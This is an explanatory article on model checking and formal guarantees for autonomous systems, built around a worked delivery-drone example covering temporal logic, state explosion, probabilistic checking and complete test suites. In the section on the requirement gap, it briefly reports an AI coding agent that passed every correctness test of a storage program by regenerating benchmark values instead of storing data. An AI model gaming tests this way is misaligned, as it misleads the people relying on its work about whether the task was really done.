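# Model checking and formal guarantees for autonomous systems, and their dependence on complete models and access to the software

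## What a formal guarantee for an autonomous system claims

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists driverless cars, space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and household robots among the present uses. Autonomy comes in degrees. In an example from *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), a robot plans its own path while a remote operator chooses the destination. Engineers also call the decision-making software "the autonomy", to distinguish it from the body, the sensors and the motors.

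Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check software. Engineers write down exactly what the system must do, describe the system in mathematical terms, and prove that the description meets the requirement in every case. In model checking, the most automatic form, a computer proves this by searching through the states of the description. Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic, the notation for many of these requirements, in 1977. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, devised model checking in the early 1980s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. Model checking is still most commonly used in hardware design.

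### Tests and proofs

A test runs the system and checks what happened. Someone who flies a drone a hundred times without incident learns something about those flights and probably about similar ones. A proof covers every possible run and establishes that none violates the requirement. Fisher and colleagues conclude that testing can confirm some good behaviours but can never rule out bad ones.

The difference matters most when a failure requires several conditions at once. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with a planner that generated its path, a safety system that braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came close to an obstacle, and a controller that limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each function was simple and sensible. But when the car had to pull away from low speed into a tight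 turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept it off the planned path and it headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The parameters were poorly chosen for the geometry of the planned paths. Test drives without such a turn would not have revealed the fault.

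### The drone and its 84,000 states

Suppose a delivery drone must keep out of a no-fly zone and land before its battery is empty. Its engineers divide the space over a small town into 500 positions, using a grid of ten by ten squares at five heights, the lowest being the ground. They record the battery charge in steps of five per cent from 0 to 100, which makes 21 levels. The autonomy software has four modes (flying, returning, landing and emergency), and satellite positioning is either available or lost. That gives 500 × 21 × 4 × 2 = 84,000 combinations.

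A computer can easily handle 84,000 combinations, but no test campaign could cover every possible flight. If positioning can drop out or come back at every step, a flight of 100 steps has 2<sup>100</sup> possible patterns of reception, about 10<sup>30</sup>, even without variations in wind or route. A proof can still cover all flights, because every flight, however long, passes only through the same 84,000 combinations.

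The example is close to the models researchers build. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) represents a drone by its mode, grid coordinates, battery charge and mission time, and leaves out its height. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) uses roughly 100,000 states and 170,000 steps between them to model a drone that inspects wind turbines. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that has a battery level from 0 to 100 and some probability of entering a forbidden zone on each move.

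A model, in this field, is a mathematical description of a system's possible states and the steps between them. The basic kind is the transition system, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define as a tuple M = (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). For the drone:

- S is the set of states, here the 84,000 combinations.
- Act is the set of actions, such as moving one position or changing mode.
- → is the set of possible steps, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state.
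- I is the set of initial states: on the ground at the depot, battery full, mode flying, positioning available.
- AP is a set of basic statements that are true or false in a given state. Three will do for now: *nofly* (the position lies in the no-fly zone), *low* (the charge is at 20 per cent or less) and *landed* (the drone is at ground level in landing mode).
- L is the labelling, which assigns to each state the statements that are true in it.

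One action may lead to several next states. A returning drone at 45 per cent charge may move one position homeward and arrive at 40 per cent, with positioning either available or lost. The model contains a step for each outcome, because the environment determines reception. A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in I and follows the steps, and its trace is the sequence of labels along it. A drone that has finished its work stays in its last state for ever, so its run is also infinite.

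### Properties in temporal logic

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do, or of how likely it must be to succeed. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "not", "and" and "implies". G p means that p is true at every point of a run from now on; F p means that p is true now or at some later point. (Many texts write □ and ◇.) The drone's first property is

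G(not nofly)

or in words: at no point of any run is the drone in the no-fly zone. The second is

G(low implies F landed)

or: whenever the battery is low, a landing follows. "Model M satisfies property P", in symbols M ⊨ P, means that every trace M can produce is a sequence for which P is true. One bad trace is enough to make the statement false.

A run violates the first formula at the moment the drone crosses the boundary. It violates the second only if the drone never lands after the battery is low, because F sets no deadline. Whether the second formula enforces the requirement to land before the battery is empty therefore depends on how the engineers model an empty battery. If an airborne drone at charge 0 drops to the ground and stays there in emergency mode, that state lacks the label *landed*, and the run counts as a violation. If someone carelessly put the label on every state at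 ground level, a crash would count as a landing and the proof would succeed. The stricter formula G(low implies (not empty U landed)), where U means "until" and *empty* marks charge 0, avoids part of the problem.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mismatch between the written requirement and what people want the requirement gap. Their example is a data storage program that an AI coding agent had to speed up. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must store the data it is given. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when they were needed instead of storing them.

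A drone that never leaves the depot satisfies both formulas perfectly. To rule that out, the engineers need a performance guarantee, and since wind and reception vary, they will usually state it as a probability:

P<sub>≥0.95</sub>[F<sub>≤60</sub> delivered]

This means that with probability at least 0.95 the drone lands at the customer's address within 60 steps. To check it, the engineers attach a probability to each step of the model. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) applies PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, to a drone that has to find objects in an arena and deposit all of them within a time limit. The model had 116,191,709 states, about 1,400 times as many as the delivery drone's, and each property took between five and fourteen minutes to check. The probability of success lay between 0.6787 and 0.7610. It is a range because the researchers rounded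 their timings both down and up and left the choice open, so the model supports a guarantee of at least 0.6787.

Most specifications are also conditional. Farrell and colleagues describe the common pattern as assumption and guarantee, in which the system ensures certain things if certain others hold. For the drone, one condition might be that the wind stays below some speed. Conditions about the world in which the system operates are called environment assumptions.

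### Ways of checking, and the access they need

Model checking examines every reachable state of a model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the specification. In theorem proving, a person constructs a logical proof using software that checks each step. This works even for infinitely many states, as when position and speed vary continuously, but it takes the most expertise, and a failed attempt doesn't automatically produce a counterexample.

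Static analysis examines program code without running it and flags probable defects, such as the use of memory the program never reserved. Some tools can prove that particular defects are absent, but many miss real errors and flag correct code. Runtime verification checks the running system against a formal specification, and its result applies only to the current run. Fisher and colleagues consider it unsuitable for properties where a single violation is unacceptable, because it may detect the violation too late. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results.

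These methods need different levels of access from the software's owner. White-box access means access to the code, the design, the learned weights of any neural network, and the signals that pass between components. Black-box access means only being able to supply inputs and observe outputs. Black-box access is enough to test a complete system, but according to Fisher and colleagues, verification in the strict sense needs more than that, because the verifier has to know how the system works in enough detail to compare that with what safe operation requires.

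An outsider can give the drone a destination, block its satellite signal, track its position and perhaps read its battery. The mode is stored inside the autonomy software, along with the charge at which "flying" changes to "returning" and the rule for what happens if positioning fails at that same moment. An outsider can guess at these from the drone's movements, but a model must specify them exactly.

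Four parties have a stake in the result. The developer builds the autonomy and so has white-box access. An independent tester evaluates the system without having built it. The regulator decides whether the machine may operate. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a finding by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations. The user operates the machine or relies on it, and usually has at most black-box access. If the developer sells a closed product, the tester and the regulator may have no more access than the user.

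### The theorem and the machine

If the model checker confirms both formulas, the developer has a theorem, M ⊨ P, about the model M, which is a mathematical object. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". The developer needs separate evidence to claim that the real drone will also stay out of the zone.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation between the two claims as an implication:

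(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model and x is the material that went into it, such as training data. The proof establishes the abstract guarantee Ĝ about m and x. The operational guarantee G concerns the real system w in its real environment e. The assumptions A connect the two guarantees, and u stands for the combination of w, e, m and x. If the drone's model allows a loss of at most one battery level per step and a gust drains two from the real drone, then A is false, and the drone may crash even though the theorem is still true.

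Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on software-controlled machines and extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. When they classified the assumptions, 53.8 per cent of the tags concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. They suspect that many authors assume accurate sensors without saying so. Few of the assumptions were in a testable form.

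An explicit assumption can still be a large one. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* mentions that a real action such as landing would have some probability of failure, for example 1 in 10,000, and sets it to zero because the study is about batteries. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but at that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 landings has nearly a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure if failures are independent.

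Engineers can greatly strengthen the link between proof and code by verifying the program itself or generating it from the verified model, and tools exist for both. But the proof still depends on a model of the world outside the program. A proof about the drone's code needs premises about how fast the battery drains and what the receiver reports when the signal fades. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a proof that a program keeps its data intact through a crash. The proof may rest on an assumption about when the storage device actually writes data to disk, and the device may not behave that way. They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the gap between model and reality is closed.

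Farrell and colleagues review the case of a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, verified the system by proof and with runtime monitors, and ran it in simulation and on a physical testbed. The limits of the physical equipment caused problems for some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and recommends runtime verification to check the models' assumptions while the system operates.

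*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) follows that advice for Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles. The researchers first proved safety and progress properties for an abstract model of the controller. To apply these properties to the real software, they built a monitor that checks whether a given stretch of driving meets the model's constraints within a chosen accuracy, and they tested this approach in simulation. The guarantee that the vehicle gets close to its next waypoint applies to the stretches that meet every constraint.

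## How a model checker searches every reachable state

The basic search that Clarke, Emerson, Queille and Sifakis devised is simple enough to do by hand on a small model. Engineers write rules for how the system can change, and a program applies them to the initial state, then to every state that results, until it finds no new states.

### What the engineers write

Nobody types in 84,000 states. The drone's engineers declare four variables (position, charge, mode and positioning) and write rules, each with a condition and an effect. The main rules in a first version might be:

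```
flying, charge above 45, positioning available  ->  move to the next position on the route
flying, charge at most 45                       ->  change mode to returning
returning, positioning available                ->  move one position homeward
returning, above the depot                      ->  change mode to landing and descend
in the air, positioning lost                    ->  hold and wait; wind may push the drone one square
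in the air, charge 0                            ->  drop to the ground in emergency mode
```

The last rule overrides the others. Each step in the air uses one battery level or none, and after each step positioning is either available or lost. The model checker follows every possible outcome. A drone that moves along its route has four possible next states (two for the charge times two for positioning). A drone that holds in place without positioning has up to 20, because each of those four can occur at up to five locations, depending on whether the drone stays where it is or drifts in one of four directions.

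Promela, the modelling language of the widely used model checker SPIN, works in much the same way. Aldea and Prelipcean (2026), in *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN*, used it on a system from the security company Bitdefender that handles a missing answer much as the drone handles a lost signal. A program on the user's computer sends data about a suspicious file to a server. If the server doesn't answer in time, the program tries an older server, and if that fails too, it runs a weaker scan locally. The model has no clock. Instead, a server can always fail to answer and the program can always stop waiting, so the search covers every order in which answers and timeouts can occur. SPIN also tries both a harmless and a malicious file in the same run.

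### Finding a violation of a safety property

To check G(not nofly), the model checker searches for a state labeled *nofly* that the drone can reach. It keeps a table of the states it has found and a list of those it still has to examine.

1. Put the initial state in the table and on the list.
2. Take the oldest state off the list. If it has the label *nofly*, stop and report a violation.
3. Otherwise, apply the rules to compute all its next states.
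4. Add each next state that is missing from the table to both the table and the list, and record which state it came from.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

Suppose the depot is at column 2, row 3, and the no-fly zone covers columns 5 and 6 in rows 3 to 5 at every height. The route climbs to height 1, runs east to column 4 and turns north. The search soon reaches a state inside the zone. It then follows the recorded origins back to the start and prints the path as a counterexample:

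| Step | Column, row, height | Charge | Mode | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, ground | 100 | flying | available |
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 95 | flying | available |
| 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 95 | flying | available |
| 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 90 | flying | lost |
| 4 | 5, 3, 1 | 90 | flying | lost |

The drone loses reception just before its turn, holds its position, and the wind pushes it over the boundary. Because the search always takes the oldest waiting state first, no shorter sequence of steps leads to a violation. SPIN normally follows one path as deep as it can before it backs up, so its counterexamples may be longer.

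The engineers might now change the rule so that a drone without reception lands at once. A second run would return another counterexample, because the wind can still push the drone one square during the descent from column 4. If they also shift the route to stay at least two squares from the zone, the checker empties the list without finding a violation.

When the list of states still to be explored is empty, the search has proved that the table contains every reachable state. The table contains the initial state and every next state of each state in it, so a run that starts in the table can never leave it, however long the run is. The table usually needs fewer than 84,000 entries because the drone never visits positions far from its route.

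*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same exploration to a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has 22,469 states. According to the paper, whoever writes the model must ensure that the test for whether two states are equal covers every relevant variable. Otherwise the program will merge states that behave differently and never explore some of them. The writer must also keep the number of states finite. If the drone's model had a step counter without an upper limit, every state would be new and the search would never end.

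SPIN also reports states in which no rule applies. If the drone's engineers had forgotten to say what happens to an airborne drone at charge 0, the search would stop there and reveal the gap. Aldea and Prelipcean dealt with a similar case by giving the older server the option to stop waiting for a reply. Without it, the server could wait forever after the user's program gave up and finished.

A property can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. "Whenever the battery is low, a landing follows" is true of a drone whose battery never gets low. To rule this out, engineers check a claim that should be false, such as G(not low), which means "the battery is never low", and expect a counterexample. Aldea and Prelipcean checked four such claims, and SPIN found a counterexample to each, including a run in which the local scan misses a malicious file.

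### Checking that something eventually happens

Checking G(low implies F landed) requires a different search, because a violation is an infinite run in which no landing follows a low battery, rather than a single state.

The standard method builds a small machine that accepts exactly these bad runs. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) credits the procedure to Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper, and SPIN implements it. The machine is a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. For the negation of the drone's property, two states are enough:

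- *Idle* is the starting state. The automaton can stay there whatever the drone does. When the battery is low and the drone hasn't landed, it may move to *pending*.
- *Pending* is the accepting state. The automaton can stay there only as long as the drone doesn't land. If the drone lands, this attempt to accept the run fails.

The move to *pending* is optional because, in a model that includes recharging, a drone could have a low battery many times and fail to land only the last time.

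The model checker runs the drone and the automaton in step. Each state of the combined system, called the product, is a pair such as (drone holding at 15 per cent, *pending*), and there are at most 84,000 × 2 = 168,000 pairs. The drone violates its property exactly if the product has an infinite run that passes through *pending* infinitely often. Since the number of pairs is finite, such a run must come back to some *pending* pair, so the checker only has to find a reachable cycle that contains one. A common algorithm does this with two nested searches. The outer search looks for reachable accepting pairs, and from each one the inner search looks for a way back to it. In symbols, the checker tests whether

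L(M) ∩ L(A<sub>¬P</sub>) = ∅

where L(M) is the set of traces the model can produce and L(A<sub>¬P</sub>) is the set of sequences the automaton accepts.

Under the original hold-and-wait rule, the drone fails this test. A returning drone at 20 per cent charge loses reception, holds its position and waits. Reception doesn't come back, the charge falls to 0, and the drone drops to the ground in emergency mode and stays there. The counterexample is a path to the crash followed by a cycle, here a single state that repeats for ever. Requiring the drone to land as soon as it loses reception removes this run as well.

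### State explosion

Adding a second drone multiplies the number of states, because each state of the first can occur with each state of the second. Two drones have up to 84,000 × 84,000 = 7,056,000,000 states, and three have up to about 590 trillion. Adding detail to the model also multiplies the number. If the engineers include ten possible wind strengths around each drone, one drone has up to 840,000 states and two have up to about 700 billion.

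Aldea and Prelipcean measured this growth. With one computer running one scan, SPIN stored 6,168 states and checked each property in under a second. With two scans in succession, it stored 314,527 states. With two computers that shared the servers and ran one scan each, it stored 22,177,616, a little more than half the square of 6,168. With two computers running two scans each, the search ran out of memory. If the number of states had again been about half the square of the one-computer figure, 314,527, SPIN would have had to store roughly 50 billion.

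*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026) surveys formal verification of the protocols that groups of computers use to agree on a shared record. It finds that checkers that store states one by one usually handle ten or fewer participants, often without modeling time explicitly. It describes these tools as good for finding design errors but unsuited to proving that a realistic large network is correct.

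State explosion pushes engineers to leave details out of their models. The quickest way to make a model small enough to check is to drop a variable, and PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends starting with the fewest components and the smallest variable ranges that will do.

### Sets of states instead of single states

Symbolic model checking works on whole sets of states. The drone's state fits into 17 bits, with nine for the position, five for the charge, two for the mode and one for positioning. Any set of states then corresponds to a yes-or-no function of these bits, which the checker stores as a binary decision diagram. This is a graph in which each node tests one bit and leads to one of two further nodes, and identical parts appear only once.

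In 20,000 states, the charge is at most 20 per cent (level 4 or below). A state belongs to this set if the two highest bits of its level are 0 and either the third bit is 0 or the last two bits are both 0. A diagram with five nodes expresses this condition. The checker starts with the set of initial states, computes all their next states in one operation, adds them to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. For the board game, Volk and colleagues report that a diagram with 946 nodes represents all 44,954 transitions.

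If two drones fly independently, the diagram for both can be about as large as the two separate diagrams together, even though it represents billions of combinations. Once they have to avoid each other, the position of one limits the position of the other, and the diagram may grow enormously. Its size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. PRISM's documentation recommends putting related variables close together but warns that performance can be unpredictable. So with the symbolic method, nobody can tell from the number of states whether a check will fit into memory. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) handles diagrams too large for main memory by working from disk, and tests the approach on sets of states with up to 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) nodes.

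### Skipping equivalent orders

Suppose two drones on opposite sides of the town each make ten moves. There are 184,756 ways to interleave the moves, all ending in the same state. Each drone can have made 0 to 10 moves at any point, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible states. Because the order makes no difference, a model checker using partial-order reduction explores just one interleaving, which has 21 states.

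This method still gives a full proof, but it only works if the moves are independent and the property doesn't depend on their order. If both drones use the same landing pad, it matters which one gets there first, so the checker has to explore both orders. For a single drone whose steps all depend on one another, the method doesn't reduce the search.

Reduction saves more work in checkers that replay each run from the beginning instead of keeping a table of states. Without it, they would have to run all 184,756 interleavings. *GPUMC* (2025) describes a checker of this kind for programs on graphics processors, where thousands of computations run side by side. According to the paper, the checker covers all behaviours of the programs it analyses, avoids redundant runs and needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

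### Searching a limited number of steps

Bounded model checking asks whether a violation can occur within k steps and translates this question into one large logical formula:

I(s<sub>0</sub>) ∧ T(s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ T(s<sub>k−1</sub>, s<sub>k</sub>) ∧ (nofly(s<sub>0</sub>) ∨ … ∨ nofly(s<sub>k</sub>))

I(s<sub>0</sub>) means that s<sub>0</sub> is an initial state, T(s, s′) means that the rules allow a step from s to s′, and the last part means that at least one of the states lies in the no-fly zone. For k = 10, the formula describes eleven states of 17 bits each, so it has 187 unknown bits, plus some auxiliary ones. A program called a SAT solver then either finds values that make the formula true, which give a counterexample, or shows that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers and arithmetic, so the engineers needn't translate the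 battery charge into bits.

If there is no solution, the drone can't enter the zone within k steps, but it might still enter later. For example, with the original rules and k = 3, the solver would find no solution, even though the drone can enter the zone at step 4. For a safety property, the bounded check is a full proof if k is at least the number of steps the search needs to reach the most distant state. That number is often large or unknown.

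*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) uses two checkers, TLC and Apalache, for models in TLA+, a specification language for distributed systems. TLC lists states one at a time and is good at finding errors in small instances. Apalache translates the model into constraints for an SMT solver and can explore behaviour that TLC can't reach.

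Solvers can also prove a property for runs of any length if someone finds an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the violation. For the corrected drone, the condition "in the air, the drone is on its route; on the ground, it is outside the no-fly zone" should work. The solver only has to check single steps to confirm it, so the formula stays small. But finding a suitable condition for a complicated system can be very hard, so the paper combines an automatic search procedure with language models.

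### Starting coarse and refining

To check the no-fly property, the engineers could drop the battery from the model and let the drone run out of charge at any moment. That leaves 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 states. Every flight in the detailed model is still possible in the coarse one, so if the drone never enters the zone in the coarse model, it never does in the detailed model.

The coarse model also allows flights that can't happen, so its counterexamples may be false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement handles these automatically. The tool replays each counterexample on the detailed model. If the run is possible there, the tool reports a real violation. If it isn't, the tool adds just enough detail to the coarse model to exclude that run, then checks again.

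The drone's battery is an example of this. Each step in the air uses one level of charge or none, because levels of five per cent are too coarse to record smaller amounts. The model therefore contains a run in which a drone hovers for ever at 15 per cent without using any charge. Under the hold-and-wait rule, the search for a cycle could have returned this impossible run instead of the crash. To exclude it, the engineers could add a counter that forces the loss of a level at least every third step, but this would triple the number of states. In difficult cases, refinement can restore most of the detail that the abstraction was supposed to remove, and for programs with infinitely many states it may never finish.

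Bisimulation minimisation reduces the number of states without affecting the results. It merges states that behave identically in every respect the properties can express. Volk and colleagues use it to shrink the board game model by 95 per cent, but the reduction varies a lot between models. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a common file format for probabilistic model checkers, gives an example in which a model of an attack on Bitcoin shrinks only from 11,475 states to 7,551.

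### Calculating probabilities

None of these searches can establish that the drone delivers its parcel with probability at least 0.95. For that, the engineers need a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, which explores the states as before and then solves equations for the probability of success from each state.

Suppose each attempt to land at the customer's address succeeds with probability 0.90. With probability 0.08 the drone has to pull up and try again, and with probability 0.02 the attempt ends in an emergency. Let p be the probability that the drone eventually lands. After a failed attempt that allows another try, it is back where it started, and its probability of success is again p. Therefore

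p = 0.90 + 0.08p + 0.02 × 0

which gives 0.92p = 0.90 and p ≈ 0.978. The developer could guarantee a success rate of 0.97.

If the true probabilities are instead 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, then p = 0.88 / 0.92 ≈ 0.957, and the guarantee is false. The model checker calculates correctly in both cases, but the result depends on probabilities that someone had to measure. If the retry rate stays at 0.08, the guarantee of 0.97 fails when the success rate of a single attempt falls below about 0.892. To tell 0.90 from 0.892 with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need records of about 6,000 attempts in comparable conditions.

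Current tools can at least calculate with the uncertainty. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, both PRISM and Storm, another widely used probabilistic model checker, accept intervals in place of exact probabilities. If the engineers know only that an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.88 and 0.90, and the retry rate is fixed, the checker returns a range from 0.957 to 0.978. The range can be much wider in a longer process. In the board game, the players win with probability 0.63 if they play as well as possible and each side of the die has a chance of 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let these chances vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the probability of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, a far larger effect than that of the players' strategy.

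Many models contain free choices as well as probabilities, for instance when the engineers have no figures for how often reception fails. Such a model is called a Markov decision process. For a guarantee, the checker takes the worst choice in every state:

p(s) = min<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

Here a ranges over the choices available in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that choice a leads from s to s′. The value is 1 in states where the drone has succeeded and 0 in states from which it can't succeed. This calculation produced the guaranteed success rate for the drone search described earlier.

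With 84,000 states there are up to 84,000 such equations, and most tools solve them by value iteration. The tool starts with 0 for every state that isn't yet a success, then repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand side of each equation to get new ones. For the landing, this gives 0.90, 0.972, 0.97776, 0.97822 and so on. The second value, 0.972, is the probability of success within two attempts. For a property with a deadline, such as delivery within 60 steps, the tool therefore stops after 60 rounds.

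When there is no deadline, value iteration needs a rule for when to stop. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) says that implementations for years stopped when the values hardly changed, which could return arbitrarily wrong results. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0005, ends in an emergency with probability 0.0005 and otherwise leads to another try. The probability of eventual success is 0.5, but the first round gives 0.0005, and a tool that stops at changes below 0.001 would return that. Newer variants calculate a lower and an upper bound and stop when the two are close, or verify their result in some other way. The guide recommends one of these variants as a default. It also compares value iteration with linear programming and policy iteration, and presents a simple family of models on which every linear-programming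 solver that used ordinary rounded arithmetic gave wrong results. Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding errors but usually takes longer.

Probabilities can also be attached to complicated temporal properties. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains that the tool then builds a product of the model and an automaton, as it does for "eventually" properties. The computation required grows polynomially with the size of the model but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so a long formula can require far more computation than a large model.

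### How large a model current tools can handle

The largest recent search of individual states among the examples here comes from *EPIC* (2026), a system in which network switches add up data from many computers as it passes through. Its developers used a TLA+ model checker to check the protocol on a small network where each computer sends three packets and at most one packet is lost. The hardest case had 439,476,508 distinct states and took 146 minutes on a machine with 75 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The checker generated 2.24 billion states in total, so it reached each distinct state about five times on average and had to recognise the repeats. Two delivery drones have up to 16 times as many states, so searching them at the same speed would take up to about 39 hours, provided the table of known states fits on the machine.

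Probabilistic checks need more memory per state, because the tool has to store numbers for each one. PRISM keeps between two and four arrays with 8 bytes per state in its default mode, and its developers expect a typical PC to handle 10 million to 100 million states. In some case studies, its fully symbolic mode has coped with 10 billion or even 100 billion. If all combinations are reachable, the drones would need:

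| Drones | States | One array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84,000 | 0.7 MB |
| 2 | about 7.1 billion | 56 GB |
| 3 | about 590 trillion | 4.7 million GB |

A PC can therefore easily check a model of one drone, even with much more detail. It can't check two in the default mode, and decision diagrams may or may not make that feasible. For three, the engineers would have to simplify the model or prove something about each drone separately. Symbolic methods such as decision diagrams haven't replaced the simpler approach. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that today's probabilistic model checkers very often list every state and transition explicitly in memory.

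Competitions measure how often the tools succeed on models that their developers didn't choose. Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, report on six tools run on 147 models in 1,953 variants. Each run had 16 GB of memory and either 30 or 60 minutes. Together, the tools found 79 per cent of the answers within these limits.

The contest also recorded wrong answers. Three tools made no mistakes, including Tapaal, which gave 182,819 scored answers. ITS-Tools got three wrong out of 183,862. Two new tools had higher error rates. TY, which its developer built with the help of generative AI, got 147 wrong out of 45,041, and petrivet got 46 wrong out of 1,867. Because a model checker can give wrong answers, engineers who rely on a proof from one can run a second, independent tool on the same model.

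## How exhaustive testing can amount to a proof

A proof about a model does not show that the program matches the model. Testers can examine this directly because they run the program itself. Under certain assumptions, researchers can construct a finite list of tests and prove that any program that passes all of them behaves exactly like the model.

If a program has no memory and accepts only ten inputs, ten tests are enough to prove it correct. But the drone's reaction to a lost signal depends on what happened earlier in the flight, so a tester would have to try sequences of inputs, which can have any length. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why no finite list of tests is enough by itself. If the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a program that behaves correctly for the first 1,000 inputs and wrongly afterwards will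 pass.

Testers have to assume something about the faults a program can have. A complete test suite is a finite set of tests that detects every fault within a stated class. In the most studied class, the program behaves like a machine with at most m states.

### Seven tests for a three-state controller

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a practical way to build such suites, now known as the W-method. In *Testing Software Design*, Chow limits the claim to control structures that engineers can model as finite-state machines. The kind used here is a Mealy machine, in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state.

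Suppose the part of the autonomy that chooses the drone's mode receives one of three reports at every step: *normal* (nothing has changed), *half* (the charge has just fallen to 45 per cent) or *lost* (reception has just failed). It responds with one of three commands: *route*, *home* or *land*. The reference model has three states. The table shows the command and the next state for each report:

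| State | *normal* | *half* | *lost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | route, Flying | home, Returning | land, Landing |
| Returning | home, Returning | home, Returning | land, Landing |
| Landing | land, Landing | land, Landing | land, Landing |

The tester sees the commands but not the states. The W-method builds each test from three parts:

1. A sequence that reaches a particular state. The program starts in Flying, *half* takes it to Returning, and *lost* takes it to Landing.
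2. An input to try in that state.
3. A sequence that identifies the state the program is in afterwards. Here a single *normal* is enough, because each state responds to it with a different command.

If the tester drops every test that only repeats the beginning of a longer one, seven remain:

| Test | Inputs | Expected commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal, normal | route, route |
| 2 | half, normal, normal | home, home, home |
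| 3 | half, half, normal | home, home, home |
| 4 | half, lost, normal | home, land, land |
| 5 | lost, normal, normal | land, land, land |
| 6 | lost, half, normal | land, land, land |
| 7 | lost, lost, normal | land, land, land |

Suppose a program with at most three states passes all seven tests, which contain only 20 inputs in total. It has responded to *normal* in three different ways (at the start, after *half* and after *lost*), so it must have been in three different states, and it has no others. The tests also cover each of the nine entries in the model's table, and the *normal* that follows each one identifies the state the program moved to. The program therefore has the same states, commands and steps as the model, and will behave as the model does on input sequences of any length.

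Each test needs its third part because a program can give the right command and still move to the wrong state. If a returning drone responded to *lost* with *land* but remained in Returning, the command would look correct, but the next *normal* in test 4 would produce *home* and reveal the fault.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the general formula:

T = P · I<sup>≤k+1</sup> · W

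P contains the sequences that reach the states, I<sup>≤k+1</sup> contains all input sequences of length up to k + 1, and W contains the sequences that tell the states apart. The tester allows for the program having up to k more states than the model, and here k is 0. Some variants of the method need fewer tests. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes one, the Wp-method, in which a test ends only with the sequences that identify the state the program should have reached.

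Checking a single requirement may take fewer tests than checking full equivalence with the reference model. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives a three-state example in which passing four tests proves that a program meets a requirement, again assuming that the program has no more than three states. The program in the example passes all four and meets the requirement, but it differs from the reference model and produces a wrong output on a fifth test, taken from the suite for full equivalence.

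### The cost of extra states

Suppose the drone's program has a fourth state, which the drone enters if it receives *half* while landing. This state behaves just like Landing, except that another *lost* makes the drone fly home without positioning. The program passes all seven tests, because none of them contains the sequence *lost, half, lost*.

To allow for a fourth state, the tester tries every sequence of up to two inputs in the middle part instead of a single input. This gives 21 tests with 81 inputs, including *lost, half, lost, normal*, which exposes the fault. Each further state triples the number of tests. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a single additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. For the three-state controller, that means:

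| Additional yes-or-no variables | States to allow for | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 189 |
| 2 | 12 | 137,781 |
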